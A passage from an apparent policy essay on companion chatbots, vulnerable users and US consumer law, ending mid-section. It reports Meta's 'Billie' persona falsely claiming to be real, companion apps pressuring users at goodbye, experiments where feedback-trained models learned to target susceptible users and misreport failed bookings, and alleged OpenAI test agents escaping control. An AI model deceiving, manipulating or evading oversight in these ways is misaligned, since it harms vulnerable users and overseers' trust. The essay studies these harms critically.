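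Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) made a stricter comparison among 415 people with dementia in Australian care homes. Residents had Paro, the same toy with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Paro improved mood more than usual care, but its only advantage over the switched-off toy was that residents looked at it and talked to it more. Part of the benefit in other trials may therefore come from having something new to hold and a visitor who brings it.

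There is less evidence on conversation. New York State's Office for the Aging gave ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, to several hundred older people and in 2023 announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. Users reported this themselves, and there was no control group. Han Li and colleagues (2023) combined 15 randomised trials of conversational agents and found that they reduced depression and distress. The effect seemed larger in older people, but few of the trials studied them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but their participants were adults in general and the longest study lasted a week. This evidence doesn't establish how talking to a machine for a year would affect a widower.

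The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in 2002 that robot pets comfort people only if those people delude themselves about what the robot is. That seems too strong, since people enjoy novels and dolls without mistaking them for something else. In any case, a chatbot that openly presents itself as a machine can keep someone company at night without inviting them to New York.

### Finding one user in a hundred

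A company could try to keep these benefits by detecting vulnerable users and treating only them differently. Suppose it has 1 million users, of whom 1% are vulnerable. Its detector flags 90% of the vulnerable users (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the others (95% specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Not vulnerable | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

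Of the 58,500 people the detector flags, 9,000 (15%) are vulnerable. As in the search for users planning an attack, most flags are false because the people sought are rare. A stricter setting might raise specificity to 99.5% and lower sensitivity to 60%. The detector would then flag 6,000 people correctly and 4,950 wrongly, and miss 4,000 vulnerable users instead of 1,000.

The detector's flags are more often correct when more of a product's users are vulnerable. If 30% of the users of a service for bereaved people are vulnerable, the original detector correctly flags 270,000 people and wrongly flags 35,000, so 89% of its flags are correct. But the company would hardly need a detector to know that it should design the whole service for people in grief.

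These calculations assume that someone can determine who is vulnerable. Doctors can test for cognitive impairment, but no test can identify the week in which the widower stops being vulnerable. If a company trained a detector on its employees' guesses about who is vulnerable, the detector's accuracy score would partly measure how well it imitates those employees.

Whether 49,500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the company does about the users it flags. It wrongly flags 5.5 users for every one it flags correctly, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a vulnerable user more than 5.5 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake. A reminder that the character is software would probably meet that test, but locking the account or calling the user's daughter probably would not. If a measure bothers users little enough, the company can apply it to everyone without having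 to detect who is vulnerable.

Even accurate detection intrudes on privacy. To look for confusion or mania, software has to analyse everybody's conversations, and the resulting list would help a swindler who stole it find victims. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, reports concerns that defining vulnerability by circumstances would make companies collect or infer more sensitive data. CIPL (2026), a privacy think tank with corporate members, warns that rules based on categories such as age or health may conflict with existing data protection law. If both objections are right, the remaining option is to protect everyone by default, which is roughly what Albert and colleagues want.

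Flagging people as vulnerable can also insult them. The widower may not want a chatbot to speak to him slowly just because he is 72 and mentioned a funeral. A diagnosis also doesn't settle what a person can decide. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions and does not treat an unwise decision as proof that they can't.

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) offers a way to separate help from paternalism. Mill thought it right to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, others should warn him and let him choose. By this standard, telling the widower that his companion is software respects his choice, but closing his account because he enjoys it too much does not. Mill made an exception for people who are delirious or in "some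 state of excitement or absorption" that prevents reflection, which could cover the woman in a manic episode. A company could respect her wishes better by letting her choose, while she is well, limits that she can't immediately remove, such as a block on late-night use.

### What the user has already told the chatbot

Sometimes a company doesn't need a detector, because the user has simply told the chatbot. Wongbandue wrote to Billie that he had had a stroke and was confused. Many chatbots now also carry such facts from one conversation to the next. This suggests an argument about what the company knows:

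1. The company's system keeps what a user discloses and uses it to shape later replies.
2. A company has whatever information its system uses to serve a customer.
3. Some disclosures, such as a recent stroke with confusion, would tell a reasonable company that the user is easier to mislead or hurt.
4. So a company whose system remembers such a disclosure knows of the vulnerability, and owes that user more care, as the council owed the worker with one good eye.

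Negligence law doesn't require actual knowledge, so a company may be liable even if nobody there read the message. The case is still different from *Paris*, where the council's managers could know things in a way that a database can't. Courts do treat a company as knowing much of what its employees learn at work, but software is not an employee. Even so, a company that invites messages and never reads them has a poor excuse for not knowing what they say.

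A second objection, to the third premise, is that what users say about themselves can be unreliable. They write fiction, joke and describe their relatives' illnesses as their own. Even a true statement may show very little, since most people who have lost a wife can still tell a chatbot from a real person. This is a good reason not to infer vulnerability from every disclosure, but the objection is weaker when several signs point to vulnerability, as they did in Wongbandue's messages.

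This argument might also encourage companies to delete what users disclose about their health and keep only details that create no duty, such as their taste in films. But a duty to search all conversations for signs of vulnerability would bring back the privacy problem. The EU proposal takes a middle course on personalised prices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, it would forbid harmful prices of this kind when a trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is vulnerable, but would not require the trader to process extra personal data to find out.

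A narrower version of the argument avoids most of these difficulties. If a company uses what a user discloses to make its chatbot more engaging, it should not be able to claim that it couldn't use the same information for safety. When a companion asks the widower how he has been sleeping since his wife died, the information is already affecting its replies, and the company could have used it to make the character more careful about professing love. This requires no new data and no list of vulnerable people. The duty would apply mainly to the deployer, which usually controls the memory, while a developer that only rents out the model may never see the conversations. A deployer could still avoid the duty by giving its companion no memory, but the companion might then forget that the widower's wife has died.

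## Deception, and when consumer law finds it

Billie told Thongbue Wongbandue that it was real, and he seems to have believed it. It is less clear whether Billie deceived him, because perhaps nobody meant him to believe it. Some definitions require an intention to mislead, while others depend only on the result. The test in American consumer law does not require intent.

### Whether a chatbot can deceive without meaning to

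James Mahon's *A Definition of Deceiving* (2007) sets out a common view among philosophers, that to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. To deceive Wongbandue in this sense, Billie would have needed a belief about what it was and the aim of giving him a different one. Researchers disagree about whether language models have anything like beliefs or aims. The transcript can't settle this, because a model with neither could produce "I'm REAL" as a likely line for such a character. There is also no direct evidence that anyone at Meta wanted users to think Billie was human. If nobody did, and Billie had no such aim, nobody deceived Wongbandue in Mahon's sense, even though he packed a bag to visit an apartment that did not exist.

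Biologists use the word more loosely, without requiring intent. Some orchids look and smell like female wasps, so male wasps try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Signals* (2010), counts a signal as deceptive if it misinforms the receiver and systematically benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. Training on users' ratings could make a chatbot deceptive in this way if users prefer characters that claim to be real, even if no employee asked for such claims. Nobody outside Meta knows whether this happened with Billie.

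*AI deception* (Park et al., 2024) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which excludes isolated mistakes. The street address Billie gave may have been an isolated mistake, but four months after the death, Meta's characters were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real.

Under definitions like these, a product can count as deceptive without proof that anyone is to blame. A finding of fraud in English law comes closer to assigning blame, but it does not always require a deliberate lie. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the directors of a tramway company told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed official consent, which it never got. The House of Lords held that this was not fraud because the directors had honestly believed the statement. But Lord Herschell explained that fraud includes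 making a false statement recklessly, without caring whether it is true. Someone at Meta who did not care what Billie told users who asked if it was real would be in a similar position. Meta's internal standards did not restrict such answers, which could mean that the people in charge did not care or had not thought about it.

The FTC's 1983 policy statement requires neither intent nor an actual victim. It sets three conditions for deception:

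1. A company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do about a product.

Intent still makes a case easier to prove. If a seller intended consumers to understand a claim in a certain way, the FTC presumes this reading is reasonable. If the seller knew or should have known the claim was false, the FTC presumes it was material.

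The rule before 1983 was easier to satisfy because a statement needed only a "capacity to deceive". A federal appeals court had said that the public the law protected included "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". Two commissioners dissented from the new wording, and the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission* reports that critics feared it would make deception harder to prove. Wongbandue, with his undiagnosed confusion, fits the court's description better than he fits the new rule's reasonable consumer.

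### A "real woman" under an "AI" label

Suppose a chatbot character on a messaging service tells an adult that it is a real woman, while the letters "AI" appear in small type under its name. The claim is explicit and false, so the main question under the first condition is whether the label corrects it. The FTC considers the overall impression, "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". It warns that fine print and routine disclaimers may not be enough, especially if the company's other conduct draws attention away from them.

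In one of its examples, the contracts of a car dealer, Peacock Buick, indicated that customers did not need credit life insurance to get a loan, but some of its salespeople misled buyers into ignoring that part. The FTC rejected the dealer's argument that the written disclosure had prevented any deception. A character who answers "I'm REAL" undermines an "AI" label in much the same way, and in Billie's case the blue check mark made the deception worse.

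In 2014 the FTC also brought a case against JDI Dating, an English company whose websites sent new members flirtatious messages from fake, computer-generated profiles called "Virtual Cupids". Members had to pay before they could reply. The profiles carried a small "VC" symbol, but the FTC still alleged deception, and the company agreed to pay $616,165. The company's motive was plainer than Meta's, since the messages were meant to sell subscriptions.

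A company could reply that its characters are fictional. An actor who plays a doctor isn't lying about his qualifications, and the FTC generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. This is a good defense when the user has set up the story, but not when the user stops playing along and asks whether they're talking to a real person. Software may sometimes confuse the two situations, but if it wrongly admits to being a machine, the only harm is an interrupted story.

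The second condition, reasonableness, is the hardest to assess. Misleading "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is enough, but the FTC does not say what percentage counts as significant. In a 1973 case about Firestone's tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if 10% or 15% of buyers had been misled.

The percentage depends on whom one counts. Suppose 100,000 adults chat with the character, 2,000 of them seriously ask whether she is real, and 600 end up believing she is. Those 600 are 0.6% of all users but 30% of those who asked. In its Danish pastry example, the FTC excused a claim misunderstood by an insignificant part "of the class of persons to whom the representation is addressed". The character addressed "I'm REAL" to the people who asked, so 30% seems the fairer figure. A company could object that most of these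 people had already seen the label. The FTC also considers how familiar the public is with a product, which will help companies more as chatbots become more common. A company that aimed the character at widowed people would face the stricter standard for targeted groups.

Materiality is easier to show. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material. According to a footnote to the policy statement, information can be material even if it affects conduct other than a purchase, so the user need not have bought anything. The footnote quotes a summary of American case law on the "more-or-less sentimental considerations that the ordinary man regards as important". Whether a correspondent exists is surely one of these considerations. Florida also argues, in its 2026 suit against OpenAI, that users pay for a free chatbot with their data, which would make the service a form of trade.

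The character is probably deceptive. This would be less certain if she had used only a human name and photograph and nobody had asked her whether she was real. An FTC statement printed in the Federal Register (2016) applies the same test to advertisements whose format misleads people about what they are. A chatbot that appears in a list of messages from friends could mislead in a similar way.

### The unfairness test

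The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even if they mislead no one. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and the practice's benefits to them do not outweigh the injury. Under the federal statute, benefits to competition also count.

A death or a broken hip is a substantial injury. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so embarrassment usually doesn't qualify. If Wongbandue had reached New York, found no apartment and gone home, his disappointment would probably not have counted either. But a practice that creates a significant risk of physical injury can be unfair before anyone is hurt.

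Whether a user could have avoided the injury depends on what he understood. A user who knew that the character was software could have stayed at home, but one who asked whether it was and got a false answer had already tried the most natural precaution. A company would again point to the label, and a court might accept that it was enough for most users.

Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how broadly one describes the practice. Companion chatbots as a whole may well do more good than harm. But the practice in question is letting a character insist that she is human when a user sincerely asks, and its only obvious benefit is a more absorbing story. A company could stop the practice and keep the rest of the product.

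For this character, the unfairness test adds little to the deception test. The unfairness test would matter more if she admitted to being software and still urged a confused man to go out at night to "meet" her. Nothing she wrote about herself would be false, but he would be in much the same danger.

Even if the FTC wins, it generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's usual way of getting money back for consumers through the federal courts. States have their own consumer protection laws, which often use the same tests and allow penalties for a first violation.

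### What the product tells users and what the company tells the public

Billie misled a man about what it was. A company can also mislead parents, customers and investors about how safe its chatbot is. Most of the recent state suits are about deception over safety, even when they describe disturbing conversations.

Lawyers have practical reasons to base a deception claim on a company's advertisements rather than on its chatbot's statements. Advertisements are public, and everyone who reads them sees the same words, while proving a pattern of false statements by a chatbot may require thousands of private transcripts. Employees also write and approve the advertisements, so the company has less room to argue that the statements are not its own.

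But a case about advertising may not address what hurt the user. Wongbandue is not known to have read any assurance from Meta that Billie was safe, and a truthful safety page would not have changed what Billie told him. A company could also respond to such a case by promising less without changing the product.

States sometimes take legal action over what AI products say about themselves. According to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026), lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke regard Pennsylvania's action against Character.AI as a landmark example of enforcement against AI products that present themselves as substitutes for licensed professionals. A claim to hold a licence is easier to check than a general claim to be safe.

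### The state suits

The table summarises the main state suits of 2026. No court has yet decided whether the allegations in it are true.

| Suit | Main laws | Claims called false or misleading | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky against Character.AI, January | State consumer protection and data privacy acts | That its chatbots were harmless entertainment | Changes to the company's practices, and money |
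| Florida against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, June | Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act; also negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | That ChatGPT is safe, reliable and adequately tested | Court orders, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages |
| Eight states against OpenAI, 14 October | Each state's consumer protection law, with privacy or child-safety laws in some | That ChatGPT is safe and trustworthy, and suitable for users from 12 or 13 | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages |
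| California against OpenAI, November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | That OpenAI tests its models securely and monitors them closely | Court orders and penalties |

Kentucky's suit is the closest of these to the New Jersey case because it concerns a companion product. The state alleges that Character.AI exposed children to sexual material and encouraged self-harm. Kentucky law allows a penalty of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, or $10,000 if the company directed its conduct at someone aged 60 or over who it should have known was substantially more vulnerable than other people. Florida has a similar provision for older victims, but the suits focus mostly on children.

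Florida's *Complaint* contains ten counts, four of them under the state's consumer protection act. Its evidence includes an OpenAI social media post stating that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", the company's description of safety as "core to our mission", and Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The post about teens is the best basis for a deception claim, because a court could compare it with what ChatGPT does when a teenager describes self-harm. OpenAI could defend the description of its mission as an aim and the promotion of GPT-5 as obvious exaggeration.

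Florida also complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not say ChatGPT can be wrong. OpenAI could point to the chatbot's on-screen warning about mistakes, but the FTC's policy statement quotes a rule that honest labelling does not excuse dishonest advertising, since people may decide to use a product before they see the label. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study by public broadcasters in which AI assistants made errors in about 45% of answers about the news. That figure covers several companies' products, so it is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT.

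One part of the Florida suit does concern what the chatbot tells its users. The state alleges that ChatGPT falsely represents itself as having human characteristics by using "I", emotional language and similar features. This goes much further than a complaint about a chatbot that claims to be a woman in New York, because nearly every chatbot writes "I" and few people take the word as proof of a human author. Florida notes that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, passed the Turing test, in which people chat with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. In that experiment, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to adopt a human persona, but only 36% without that instruction. The result shows how convincing a character like Billie can be, but not that people using ordinary ChatGPT think they are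 writing to a person.

Intent matters more in the same suit's separate claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, where Florida will normally have to prove that OpenAI knew its statements were false. Under the consumer protection act, the state can win an order against a deceptive practice without proving intent. To collect penalties, it must show that the violation was "willful", but the act also counts a violation as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

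The size of those penalties depends on how a court counts violations. For a false statement seen by a million people in Florida, the maximum would be $10,000 if the court counted the statement once and $10 billion if it counted each person separately. Florida also wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. On 28 September, the state asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before the court decides the case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

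Eight states sued OpenAI in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, although each state filed separately. The main charge, they write, is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states argue that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety partly through its former non-profit structure, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. Nebraska is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

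The states also allege that ChatGPT itself misleads people. Iowa alleges that it feigns compassion while preying on vulnerable users. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Arizona's allegation that the chatbot sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. Some of the states' demands have little to do with consumers. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the demands include restrictions on developing self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

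OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that "no system can be perfect". It added that policies should apply to the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards. These measures may support its more recent safety claims, but they can't make an earlier claim true if the protections did not exist when the company made it.

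The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Neither figure is very informative about the teenagers at risk. If 99% of teenagers used it for 12 minutes a day and the other 1% for five hours, the average would still be just under 15 minutes.

Other states have brought similar cases. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The states have a recent success to imitate, since Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram.

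In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had misled customers and the public by claiming that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The case doesn't involve lonely or elderly users, but it rests on the same legal theory, that the company described its precautions as better than they were. California also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI knew that its models did not behave predictably.

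### The federal inquiry

The FTC began looking at companion chatbots before any of these suits. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their products. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes the inquiry as an investigation of potential harm to children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they tell users and parents about the risks.

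The FTC opened its chatbot inquiry under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law. The companies' answers could help it judge what chatbots tell users as well as what companies advertise. But such studies are slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. No report or enforcement case from the chatbot inquiry is publicly known, and states have meanwhile acted on their own. Because the inquiry concentrates on minors, it may reveal little about adults like Wongbandue.

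### Does it help to tell people they are talking to a machine?

The remedy for deception is usually disclosure, and several legislatures now require chatbots to identify themselves. Experiments suggest that disclosure can change what people do, at least with strangers. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers did not know that the caller was a chatbot, it sold as well as skilled employees and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers thought the identified chatbot knew less and cared less, although its abilities had not changed. This is good evidence that the difference between a machine and a human is material in the FTC's sense, and that a company can lose sales by disclosing it.

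Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar effect in a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Bots were better than humans at getting players to cooperate when the players thought the bots were human, but they lost this advantage when players learned that they were playing with a bot.

Disclosure also changes how people feel about a reply. In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written responses to their emotional experiences. Participants found the responses more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Some of the comfort a user takes from a chatbot that claims to be human may therefore depend on believing that claim. But descriptions of a chatbot can also increase trust in it. Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) gave 310 people the same kind of mental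 health chatbot, and those told that it had caring motives rated it as more trustworthy and effective. A company could truthfully label its product "AI" and undo much of the caution this creates by also saying that the product cares about its users.

Labeling a chatbot's arguments as AI-written may not make them less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Most participants believed the labels saying who wrote the messages, but knowing that the author was an AI did not significantly reduce the messages' effect. This is reasonable if people were judging the arguments, because an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. A message like "I'm waiting for you" is different because its force depends entirely on someone actually waiting.

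The evidence on attachment is weaker, but it gives little reason to expect labels to prevent attachment. Annabell Ho and colleagues (2018) had 98 people talk about their feelings or about facts with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a person. The partner was always a person. Talking about feelings helped participants roughly equally whichever they believed. Linnea Laestadius and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 online posts by users of the companion chatbot Replika and found that some users felt responsible for its needs and emotions even though they knew it was software.

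Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old Character.AI user whose mother sued the company after his suicide, chatted beneath a notice that everything the characters said was made up. According to press accounts, he knew the character he loved was not a person. In messages that Rinkerman reprints, the character asked him to stay faithful to it, and he promised to "come home". A rule requiring only a clear label would have changed little in those conversations. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo have since warned that frequently reminding users they are talking to a machine could even harm some isolated people when they most need support.

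None of these experiments included people with dementia, followed participants for months, or compared a permanent label with an honest answer when a user asks. The difference between the two could be large, because users can miss a label among everything else on the screen, while someone who asks whether a character is real is already waiting for the answer. An honest answer might well have kept Wongbandue at home. It would do less for a widower who already knows his companion is software and still stays up late talking to it.

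## Manipulation and emotional dependence

If a widower stays up late with his companion chatbot because he enjoys the conversation, nobody wrongs him. But if the chatbot writes that it hates being left alone each time he types "good night", he may stay because leaving feels unkind, even if he doesn't believe it. This looks like manipulation, meaning influence that exploits a person's weaknesses instead of giving them reasons to weigh.

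Persuasion gives such reasons. Coercion leaves someone no acceptable alternative, as when a robber demands a wallet. The victim of coercion knows what is happening. Deception causes a false belief. Manipulators often deceive, but they can also use the truth, for example by reminding the widower of his wife's birthday just before his subscription runs out.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

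Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that the defining feature of manipulation is that it is covert. Unlike someone who gives in to an argument or a threat, a manipulated person does not know what moved them. Their companion paper, *Online Manipulation* (2018), calls manipulation "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". They object to it mainly because it undermines autonomy, a person's capacity to make their own decisions.

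*Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The widower might know why his companion pleads with him and have decided he likes it.

The philosopher Michael Klenk (2022) has proposed a different definition, in which manipulation is careless rather than hidden. A manipulator wants to influence someone and picks whatever method works, without caring whether it shows the person any good reason to act. On this account, a salesman who mentions a car's real merits only because they help sell it is manipulating the buyer, even if everything he says is true.

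The two accounts differ when applied to chatbots. A companion chatbot might write "I'll miss you" as a widower leaves, and we can grant that something in the program makes this true. The same words from his daughter would be information he could weigh. On Susser and colleagues' account, the chatbot's words are manipulative if the company favours such lines because they lengthen sessions and he doesn't know it. A notice explaining the policy would remove most of the secrecy, but it would make no difference on Klenk's account, which depends only on why the chatbot produces the line.

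A second chatbot flatters a user about her business plan. If the plan is bad and she believes the praise, the flattery is wrong under both accounts. But people often recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway. Little is hidden in that case, but the flattery is still careless because the chatbot would have praised any plan.

A third chatbot urges a lonely user to see his friends. If it reminds him that he felt better after lunch with one of them last week, that is persuasion under both accounts. If it pretends to be offline on Saturday so that he has to go out, that is manipulation under both accounts, although the result may be good for him and many people would forgive it.

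Klenk's account seems to suit language models better, because it focuses on how the replies were selected and doesn't require anyone to have a secret plan. The company that chose what to reward in training was capable of caring about a user's reasons, though the model may not be.

### How training for approval can produce manipulation

If some users reward replies that are bad for them, training a chatbot for approval or engagement will make those replies more likely, even if no one asked for them.

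Some companies have trained chatbots directly for engagement. Robert Irvine and colleagues (2023) at Chai Research, which runs a companion app, trained a model to choose replies that kept conversations going. In tests on new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Ordinary people also seem to reward replies that don't serve them well. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) had participants talk to chatbots about personal conflicts. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person, but they rated its replies higher and were more inclined to use it again.

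The early demonstration of where this can lead is by Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. Conversations that earned strong approval or disapproval became the training data for the next round. After a few rounds, harmful behaviour had appeared in all four of the situations they tried:

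- When simulated users wanted to return to drugs, violence or theft, the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the risks.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

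At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then made the first situation more realistic by having only 2% of users reward them. The background descriptions implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, encouraging the susceptible users and giving the rest sensible advice. It also learned this when the descriptions did not state that anyone was gullible.

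A hypothetical example shows why training on user approval can favour models that give harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the susceptible 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. A model that is always honest earns approval in 79.0% of conversations, and one that encourages everybody earns it in 11.6%. A model that encourages only the susceptible users earns it in 80.2%. The company would see approval rise by about one percentage point over the honest model and could easily conclude that the product had improved.

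Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety examples, but these did little to reduce the harm even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

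The experiment shows that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble and wrote the instructions that made the simulated users easy to exploit. The largest model they tried had 27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. But the basic mechanism has since appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which the company withdrew.

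A later experiment with real people found that the timing of ratings is also a problem. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave British adults chatbots that differed in how hard they tried to form a relationship, through humour, apparent emotion, stories about themselves and interest in the user. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Developers usually collect ratings on single conversations, when the friendlier chatbot's advantage is greatest. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones sought relationships more.

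### What companion apps write when a user says goodbye

When a user says goodbye is a convenient time to look for manipulation, because he has just stated what he wants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye and collected the app's reply, for a total of 200 replies per app. Two people judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

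The judges found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. Together that is 374 of 1,000 replies, the paper's headline figure of 37%. They found none in the sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, and including it would lower the share to 31%. Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. Chai's figure was low even though the company had trained a model to prolong conversations, so training for engagement evidently doesn't have to produce a chatbot that pleads with users to stay.

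To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six fixed replies, and participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, which used a slightly cooler version of the neutral goodbye, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

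| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Needs the user and begs | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

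The largest effect De Freitas and colleagues found was a gain of about three messages and 80 seconds. They describe it as a 14-fold increase in messages, a ratio that is so high because people who got the neutral goodbye wrote almost nothing. Part of the gain probably came from ordinary conversation, since "I want to say one more thing" naturally prompts the reply "What is it?" and a plain goodbye doesn't. The experiment did not include a chatbot reply that invited an answer without pressuring the user.

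Curiosity and anger accounted for the extra messages, not enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% were polite about it. When a character refused to let go of one participant's arm, the participant told it they might be back after 8 p.m.

The last column of the table matters for regulation because competition between apps won't remove a tactic that doesn't drive customers away. Begging and grabbing put people off, so a company might drop them for commercial reasons. But the hint of something left unsaid kept people longest and made them no more likely to quit.

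None of this shows what happens to someone who has talked to the same character for a year. The participants were paid adults who had met Jessie 15 minutes earlier, and nobody measured their well-being. The audit also can't show whether the apps' designers wrote such replies, whether training rewarded them, or whether the models were imitating needy lovers in fiction.

Long-term users describe similar pressure well before the goodbye. In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one woman said her companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another participant complained of being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs. A third said that when her parents objected to her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the concert was to her. A sympathetic friend might have said the same, which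 is partly why such remarks are hard to regulate.

### Heavy use and heavy users

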